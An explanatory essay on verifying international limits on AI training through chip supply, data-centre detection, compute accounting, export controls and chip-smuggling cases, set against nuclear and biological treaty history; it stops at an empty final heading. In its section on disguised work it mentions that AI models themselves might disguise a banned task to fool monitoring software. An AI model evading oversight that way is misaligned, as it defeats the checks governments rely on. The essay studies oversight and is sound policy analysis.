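Biological weapons have rarely been used, even without inspectors. Japan used them in China in the 1930s and 1940s, and estimates of the dead range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. Historians have documented only small cases after that, such as the contamination of wells by Israeli forces in 1948 and, probably, poisonings by Rhodesian forces in the 1970s. No government today admits to having biological weapons.

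One explanation for the rare use of biological weapons is a shared norm that using disease as a weapon is always wrong. Another is that generals, like Nixon's advisers, have seen little use for such slow and unpredictable weapons. Chemical weapons offer a rough test because they face a similar norm but work within minutes. Iraq used them against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used them in its civil war after 2011. Both faced few consequences at first. This suggests that the norm against biological weapons has held partly because few governments were tempted to break it.

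The record of non-use is also poor evidence that the BWC's ban on possession works, because countries can have weapons without using them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. The Soviet Union built a huge biological arsenal while it was a member of the BWC and never used it in a war. The United States accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive biological programmes now, which both deny.

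Still, the norm seems to make the weapons less valuable. North Korea parades its missiles through its capital because it wants its enemies to fear them. A government that has to deny owning a biological weapon cannot use it that way, and it also has to worry that any employee might defect. These drawbacks matter mainly to governments, which need allies and trade, and would have meant little to a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

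## The case for overseeing AI through its computing hardware

The chips that train AI models are physical objects that few companies can make, so many researchers treat advanced chips as AI's counterpart to plutonium and highly enriched uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that proposals to stop dangerous AI from spreading often focus on the supply of chips. Critics of the analogy object that AI has uses across the whole economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the work. These are good reasons not to treat an AI model like a warhead, but they are less convincing as objections to overseeing data centres like nuclear reactors.

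### Few makers and large buildings

Frontier AI developers need thousands of specialised chips, and nearly all of these depend on the same few suppliers, which Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe in *How to Catch a GPU*. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this fast memory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would have to be too large and complex.

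Chipmaking machines are currently a tighter chokepoint than uranium. Many countries have uranium in the ground, and Iraq, Iran and North Korea all worked on enrichment in secret. But China is trying to develop its own machines, so the chokepoint may not last.

Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. Researchers often measure computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes, and nearly all of that power turns into heat. A building of about 2,000 square metres could hold them, but it would need cooling towers, which are rare on buildings that small. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, tested software that searches satellite images for data centres, and it found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample.

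Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres of that size. That was probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since. Still, the IAEA already checks just over 1,300 places, so the number of large data centres would not overwhelm an inspectorate of similar size.

### An AI "significant quantity"

Inspectors would need to know how much hidden computing matters and how soon they have to find it. Suppose a rule bans training runs of more than 10^26 operations. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40 per cent of that speed. The run then needs

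10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days

where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. The table gives the time that clusters of different sizes would need to reach this limit and three others.

| Chips | 10^24 operations | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
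| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

Under a limit of 10^26 operations per training run, the AI equivalent of a significant quantity would be 2.9 million chip-days. Unlike the 8 kg of plutonium, this amount includes time, so the deadline for detection depends on how many chips the hidden site has. Inspectors would have 29 days to find a site with 100,000 chips and 290 days to find one with 10,000. They would need to find it before the run ended, because after that the developer could copy the finished weights elsewhere.

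A limit of 10^26 looks fairly practical on these figures. Satellites have a good chance of spotting a site large enough to break it within a year, while a site of 1,000 chips would take eight years. But with a limit of 10^24, those 1,000 chips would need only a month and satellites probably would not reveal them, so a stricter limit is much harder to check. Newer chips do several times as much work as an H100, so an even smaller hidden site could break the limit.

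### Where treaty proposals set the limit

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction, has drafted a complete treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban large training runs and monitor smaller ones. The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, because limiting computing alone would not stop models from improving.

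Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Some of these also limit a cluster's speed, and the table shows those limits as equivalent numbers of H100s.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Approval or monitoring above | Limits on a cluster |
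|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 operations | 10^22 | No more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 100 H100s, ban above 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence above 1,000 H100s, ban above 100,000 |

The strictest ban sets its limit a thousand times lower than the loosest. By contrast, critics of the IAEA's figure for plutonium differ from it by less than a factor of three, because everyone is estimating the same physical process. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, so they chose a low limit. It would rule out new training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 and which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

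The 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would be especially hard to enforce. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit in two servers. They would need five years to reach 10^24 operations, so the limit is a reasonable safeguard against banned runs. But they would reach 10^22 in 18 days, so a developer could do a run that requires approval on a cluster too small to require monitoring. Scher and colleagues also accept that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that governments do not yet have the political will to agree to it.

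### Six sources of evidence

To enforce any limit on AI training, inspectors have to check what a developer says its chips did and look for computing the developer did not declare. In Iraq before 1991, the IAEA checked what the government had declared but did not look for undeclared nuclear activity, so it missed the weapons programme.

Baker and colleagues divide both jobs into specific checks. For declared work, a verifier must confirm that the models and their outputs came from the computing described, and that the models meet the rule's standard. For undeclared work, the verifier must confirm that known data centres have no unexplained computing time, and that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips. The framework covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

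Baker and colleagues propose six "layers" of verification that would provide largely independent evidence. If fully developed, each layer could check compliance on its own, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features on the chip | The chip keeps records of what it ran, for confidential analysis | Governments may not trust the chip's maker, and may have to replace insecure chips |
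| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate how much work the chips did, while trusted chips repeat samples of it | Researchers still have to design tests that catch faked work |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | It depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
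| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Governments could use the last three almost immediately, since none of them needs new technology. The history of biological weapons suggests that governments should take them seriously, because a defector did more than any treaty procedure to expose the Soviet programme. A large training run also needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, so many people may notice signs of it. But a government that hides a run will try to keep most of them from learning its purpose, and can threaten those who know.

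*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates ordinary inspections of data centres, chip factories and warehouses as "currently deployable", though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It cites work by Miles Brundage and colleagues, who judged that the highest level of assurance was not yet feasible. That level would combine short-notice visits with hardware checks and continuous monitoring for active deception.

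The technical layers have advanced, mostly in theory, since Baker and colleagues published their framework in July 2025. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record evidence of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. This would help with one of the hardest problems, which is that rival governments may not agree on any chip they both consider safe. But verifiers would still need ways to work out from the raw evidence what the cluster had computed and whether that broke a rule.

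### Keeping accounts of computing

Baker and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for checking that a data centre's declared work adds up to the total its chips could have done. It resembles the yearly balance at a plutonium plant, and the same formula shows how well it could work. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year. If inspectors could account for them with a standard error of 1 per cent, or 365,000 chip-days, the smallest diversion they could reliably detect would be

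3.29 × 365,000 ≈ 1.2 million chip-days

This is less than half of what a developer needs for 10^26 operations, so a secret run of that size would show up in the accounts. As with plutonium, the largest sites are the hardest to account for. At a site with a million chips, the smallest detectable diversion would be 12 million chip-days, enough for four such runs. If the limit were 10^24 operations, about 40 banned runs could fit within the measurement error even at the smaller site.

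Assuming an error of 1 per cent is also optimistic. Inspectors can measure a site's electricity accurately, but the same electricity can produce different amounts of useful work. If a developer declares that its run used 40 per cent of the chips' speed when they ran at 44 per cent, it could use the difference for a secret project a tenth as large as the declared one. Baker and colleagues say that predicting the best achievable efficiency and power use of a given task is an open research problem.

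Doubts about a record are easier to resolve in compute accounting than in nuclear accounting. A verifier who doubts a training record can rerun part of the training on trusted chips, while explaining a discrepancy at a plutonium plant can require cleaning out the equipment.

### What smuggled chips show

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the evidence so far on how well governments can track such chips is not encouraging. According to *Troubling and potentially telling* (Gioino, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted in December 2026, after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, that some of the company's chips had ended up in China. He said Nvidia had not known.

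Senators also pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting chips. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, writes that Megaspeed ended 2023 with only $5.7 million in cash and no experience running data centres. It then raised billions of dollars and spent them on AI chips, which sellers could ship without a licence because on paper the company was Singaporean. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but the company kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. After two hearings, nobody could say publicly how many chips had reached China. By contrast, the IAEA knew Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent to a tenth of a kilogram before the first attacks.

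Other cases have reached the courts:

- **New York:** In October 2026 Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor linked to the server maker Super Micro, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to smuggle goods, as AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, puts the scheme at $2.5 billion. Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges against him.
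- **California:** Federal agents arrested the owner of a technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).
- **Taiwan:** Prosecutors charged nine people over 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers. They called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

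EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) summarises the indictment in the New York case. In August 2025 Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at a buyer's site. Prosecutors allege that these were dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. That December, just before a visit by American officials, Sun and others were allegedly recorded using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers.

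Inspectors need to test servers as well as count them, just as IAEA inspectors would not accept a count of closed cans as proof that they held plutonium. If even half the servers had been dummies, an inspector who switched on ten at random would have had a 99.9 per cent chance of finding at least one. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests several checks, including video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and short-notice requests to send back particular chips, which a buyer who had sold them could not do. It also describes export controls as a chance to test methods that a later international agreement could use.

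The smuggling cases show that export licences and companies' own checks are not enough. They are weaker evidence that a treaty would fall short, because exporters have mostly sold chips without a system for tracking them afterwards, and China has no duty to help the United States find them. The nuclear equivalent would be the suppliers' groups without the IAEA. If China joined a treaty, inspectors could visit its data centres, but a government that wanted to cheat could still use the same middlemen.

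### Tighter rules on exports

The American government tightened its rules on 19 November 2026, and advanced chips now need a licence to go to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the risk of diversion as the reason. The rule also covers Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

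The rental rule sets a threshold that resembles a significant quantity. A licence is necessary when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the threshold is

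12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

With 750 chips, a company would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations, but only 39 days to reach 10^24.

Congress is considering a further step, the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them. One option is for each chip to answer a signal from a computer at a known location. Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal and answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip cannot be much more than 1,000 km away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer unless they extract the chip's secret key and answer from elsewhere.

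The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

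The bill also lets the Commerce Department choose inspections instead of location checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out that the March 2026 version calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise visits, so a dishonest buyer could prepare. This seems a serious weakness, given the dummy servers. Rehman also objects that the department would have up to a year after the law passed to impose the requirement.

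### Chips already sold

Even perfect tracking of new chips would miss those already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million unaccounted for. If each were as powerful as an H100, a tenth of them could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month.

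Regulators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers 15 per cent of the chips, though it concentrated on the largest sites and used only public information. Inspectors with access to sales records, electricity bills and staff should be able to locate a much larger share.

Small sites would still be hard to detect. All four data centres that Clymer's software missed drew less than 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. A government could also disguise a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

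The IAEA faced a similar problem whenever a country with an existing nuclear programme accepted safeguards. Plutonium samples showed that North Korea's first declaration was false, but a chip carries no comparable record of its past. However, chips wear out and fall behind newer ones, while plutonium lasts for thousands of years. If governments tracked all new chips, the hidden stock of older chips would gradually matter less, unless developers learned to train dangerous models with much less computing.

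That is a reason to start tracking early, even with an incomplete system. Baker notes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and that the first nonproliferation inspections covered only research reactors. By his rough estimate, inspecting large data centres would cost governments about as much as nuclear inspections do, or less.

### Scattered sites and disguised work

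A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days if the connections between them caused no delay. In practice, exchanging large amounts of data between sites slows training, but researchers are finding ways to train with less communication. The November export rule accounts for such splitting by counting linked data centres as one.

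However, scattering the chips gives inspectors more chances to find some of them. If each of the hundred sites had a 3 per cent chance of discovery, and these chances were independent, the chance that inspectors found at least one would be

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 per cent

The developer would also still need to acquire 100,000 chips. Scattering is therefore a serious threat to a limit of 10^24, which a single small site could break, but less of a threat to a limit of 10^26.

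The harder problem is telling permitted from forbidden work at a site that inspectors already know about. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Training usually involves more traffic between chips, so software could try to recognise training from the traffic pattern. But developers now train models partly by having them produce and grade huge numbers of answers, which looks much like serving customers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that users, or the AI models themselves, might disguise a banned task to fool such software. The November rule has the same problem because it exempts chips that recommend products or videos, and an exporter cannot tell from the chips whether a Chinese social media company is using them for that.

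If the developer has to declare each task and let inspectors repeat samples of it, the inspectors don't have to guess from the outside. They then only need to check that the declaration is true and complete, much as the IAEA does with a plant's ledger. If doubts remain, they can insist that the operator switch off the chips, and use a meter to confirm that no power is reaching them. This is Koopmanschap and Barten's last resort, and it would work technically, but they do not assess whether governments would accept it. A shutdown would also cut off every hospital, bank and business using the data centre for permitted work.

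## The case that AI will spread the way biotechnology did

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which drafted the strictest of the proposed treaties on training. He supports controls on chips, but most of his paper is about how governments could lose the ability to use those controls. Many of the reasons he gives for this have parallels in biology.

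Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The best of these open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a copy takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or a little over two hours. The yeast in the earlier example needed 40 hours to grow from a gram to a tonne. Each copy of a model still needs a machine to run on, but not a large one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

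Copies of a model are also hard to get rid of. Developers spread a model over many chips during training and save versions of it along the way, so a government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that no copy remained. Inspectors could check that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs, but Barnett says that verifying the deletion of a model's weights is an unsolved problem. He concludes that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained, because containing them afterwards would be far harder.

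The same model can help a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor customers' requests and ban some customers, as Anthropic did in the cases of biological misuse that Panjabi describes. Nobody can ban a person who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, and who can also retrain it to stop refusing requests.

Methods spread too. Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on how to train a model across scattered sites.

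### The compute needed for a given ability is falling

A limit of 10^26 operations is useful only while dangerous models need about that much training. Better algorithms and better training data reduce the amount. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h months, then

time needed = h × log₂(old requirement ÷ new requirement)

A tenfold fall takes about 3.3 halvings. If the halving time h is 8 months, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 27 months. The 8-month figure is an older estimate by Epoch AI. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, lists it alongside two others of 6 and 7½ months.

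Several recent estimates suggest faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It uses families of models trained in the same way to estimate how much ability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls sixfold each year. Anson Ho gave a personal best guess of tenfold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026.

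Other methods give very different estimates. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates a fall of about 3.5 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the cheapest model to reach each level of ability and estimates 60 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) relies on experiments with small models, and its results imply about 2.2 times a year.

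| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time (h) | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 times | 10 months | 34 months |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 6.6 months | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 times | 3.6 months | 12 months |
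| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

If Ho's best guess is right, it is as though the significant quantity of plutonium fell from 8 kg to 800 grams in a year. Chips also get cheaper and faster, which adds to the effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors would have to monitor either a growing amount of computing or a large amount from the start.

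### Why the estimates differ so much

Ho thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50 times a year, so a tenfold fall could take from 7 to 40 months. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models soon score so well on a test that it no longer separates them. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in the later stages of training, where developers have recently concentrated their effort. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all made by Meta, and the results ranged from almost no improvement to 50 times a year.

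Another difficulty is that some improvements help large training runs more than small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer at a scale of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10^16. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 88 per cent of its estimated efficiency gains to two changes of this kind.

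This strengthens the case for limits on compute. Someone with a small hidden cluster would gain less from new methods than the yearly averages suggest, and a treaty that stopped training runs from growing might itself slow the fall in compute needed. But the study extrapolated to 10^23 operations from experiments that went no higher than 10^18. Ho suspects that better training data accounts for much of the progress instead, and data is as easy to copy as weights.

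### How far open-weight models trail

On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Epoch AI had put the average gap at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. By comparison, the Soviet Union needed four years after the first American nuclear test in 1945 to test its own bomb, even with the help of spies.

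The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider for some dangerous skills. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on tests of hacking ability, matched the leading closed models of six or seven months earlier.

These figures may understate the leaders' advantage. According to the newsletter Interconnects, a popular index probably makes open models look closer to the frontier than they are, and the best closed models will probably keep being the first to handle new tasks while the others catch up. The figures also leave out any stronger models that companies have not released. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a gap that repeatedly widens when one company makes an advance, then narrows as others work out what it did and copy it. A measurement taken just after an advance will therefore look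 very different from one taken a year later.

Still, the gap is small given how much less compute the trailing companies have. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If compute alone determined who could build a capable model, companies with so little of it should be further behind.

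### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Distillation is one way to make up for a lack of chips. In September 2026 American authorities accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

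In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University started with only about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to save a good answer from one expensive query and train on it repeatedly.

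Customs officers will not see such a transfer. The American company might notice it, but 100 accounts could share the work, each collecting only 50 answers. A student learning mathematics and a developer training a rival model may also ask the same question, differing only in their purpose, which is what matters under the general purpose criterion too. Distillation on an industrial scale takes far more questions and should be easier to spot, but the only sure way to prevent it is to deny customers access to the model.

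Distillation is also legal and common outside China, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, American officials warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials replied that distillation was a standard technique. According to an American official, they said they were open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers, in turn, build products on Chinese open-weight models.

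People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. The same official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three is neutral, and it is impossible to tell who is right from the size of the gap alone, because all of these factors would shrink it.

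Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too much would depend on other people's breakthroughs. So it helps followers stay close behind the leaders more than it helps them get ahead.

### Matching the rules to the technology

Michael Vermeer's 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer argues that the right model for governing AI depends on how dangerous it is, how much it costs to develop, and whether governments can control the physical things it needs.

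| Risk | Cost of entry | Physical assets | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | High | Governments can monitor and control them | Nuclear technology: possibly an "IAEA for AI" |
| Minimal | Any | Less important | The internet: standards agreed mostly by private organisations |
| Serious | Low | Hard to control | Genetic engineering: norms and guidelines that scientists, companies and public bodies work out together |

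Vermeer uses "genetic engineering" to mean the research rules that grew out of the Asilomar meeting, and he deliberately leaves out biological weapons. Encryption is his more worrying comparison for AI. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption, but motivated users abroad obtained it anyway. American software companies lost sales, and designers built weak "export-grade" options into products, which left security holes that people were still finding in 2023. Vermeer therefore warns governments against any policy that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

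An AI ability can move from the first row of the table to the third. When it is new, only a company with a huge data centre can produce it. A few months later anyone may be able to download it, and after some years someone with a small cluster may be able to train it from scratch. Rules modelled on the IAEA could suit the newest models but do little about models a year behind them.

The factor in the third row offers only modest protection. The pause before Asilomar held partly because scientists broadly agreed on the dangers. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, despite his country's regulations and public warnings from other researchers. Some colleagues had known about the work but didn't stop him. He went to prison, but only after the babies were born. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, but Vermeer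 notes that even many of its signatories ignored it.

### Controls at the point of use

If governments cannot control who has a model, they can still control other things an attacker needs. Screening DNA orders is one example, and it applies whether the customer designed the sequence with a closed model, an open one or a textbook.

Computer attacks have no equivalent of the DNA supplier, because an attacker can do everything with software. The closest substitute for a control at the point of use is to fix the target's weaknesses before an attack. If open-weight models are six or seven months behind the strongest models at hacking, companies with early access to the strongest models have about that long to find and fix weaknesses before many more people can look for them.

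Governments could instead try to monitor everyone who runs a dangerous model. Barnett thinks this may be too difficult, since inspectors would have to supervise even very small clusters.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad set of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them. Resilience means limiting damage and recovering quickly, for example with backup systems in hospitals or stocks of protective equipment. It does not require a treaty or an inspector, and it can work against a model nobody knew existed.

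Their confidence in this approach rests partly on their view that AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), comparing AI to electricity and the internet.

That reasoning is more convincing for ordinary uses than for attacks. A hospital may need years to reorganise its work around AI, but a criminal can start using it sooner. Whether resilience is enough depends on how quickly harm spreads compared with the response. Banks can reverse some fraudulent payments within days, but the first COVID-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast for a vaccine.

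Barnett worries most about models that could cause a catastrophe directly or automate the research that leads to such models. Society might get no chance to recover from the first mistake. Kapoor and colleagues take automated AI research seriously, but they see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. If they are right, governments have longer to adapt, but developers replace their models every few months, so these results may soon be out of date.

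### How much time oversight buys

Supporters of overseeing the leading developers reply that the newest abilities still appear first in a few companies. They only need to delay AI's spread while others prepare, not prevent it permanently. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time.

The length of the delay depends on whom the rules cover. If they cover only the leading American companies, they buy roughly three or four months for general abilities and six or seven for hacking, because developers elsewhere can then publish something similar. If the rules covered every developer with a large data centre, including those in China, the next threat would be a small hidden site. With 1,000 H100s, such a site can do 10^24 operations in 29 days, so it could train today's 10^26 models in a month once the compute they need had fallen a hundredfold. That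 would take

- about two years at Ho's best guess of tenfold a year
- about four and a half years if h is 8 months
- between 14 months and nearly seven years across Ho's 80 per cent range.

The larger gain therefore comes from including China, and it would disappear as soon as any developer published or lost control of the weights of a dangerous model. Restrictions on research could lengthen the delay. Barnett notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit them unnoticed for a secret project. But restrictions on human researchers would matter much less once AI could do their work.

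Governments have been slow to use the time they already have. President Trump ordered a revised American policy on DNA screening in May 2025, and it took 18 months to appear. Given their usual lag, open-weight models had probably caught up with the leading models of May 2025 by that September, more than a year before the policy came out.

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), finds that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". This funding can pay for equipment and research, but it can't make governments issue rules on time.

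Governments also may not know when time is running out. Barnett thinks nobody can yet say how many untracked chips would be too many, or predict what a model will be able to do before its developer trains it. He wants governments to start tracking chips and requiring developers to report new capabilities now, while these steps are still fairly cheap.

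## What the treaty record says about today's AI commitments

Some researchers distrust the analogies behind the claims that governments can oversee AI like uranium and that AI will spread like biotechnology. Hatz cites critics who say that AI is developing faster and less predictably than nuclear technology did. They add that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas by the end of 1945 everyone knew what the atomic bomb had done to Hiroshima.

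Hatz replies that we can learn from a precedent by seeing why it doesn't fit. For example, stolen plutonium shows up as a shortfall in a plant's accounts, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original, so taking inventory can't safeguard them. That is a reason to look at chips instead. Hatz also finds that old proposals, even failed ones, make ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss.

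Her favourable view of the analogy depends partly on which works she reviewed. All 43 had to draw on nuclear history and make recommendations for AI, which probably excluded anyone who thought the comparison worthless. They also all draw on a single nuclear age, and nobody can rerun it with a different treaty. Comparing it with the biological and chemical treaties helps a little, since governments made different choices each time. But with so few cases, any lesson needs checking against the examples that contradict it.

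### The commitments in late 2026

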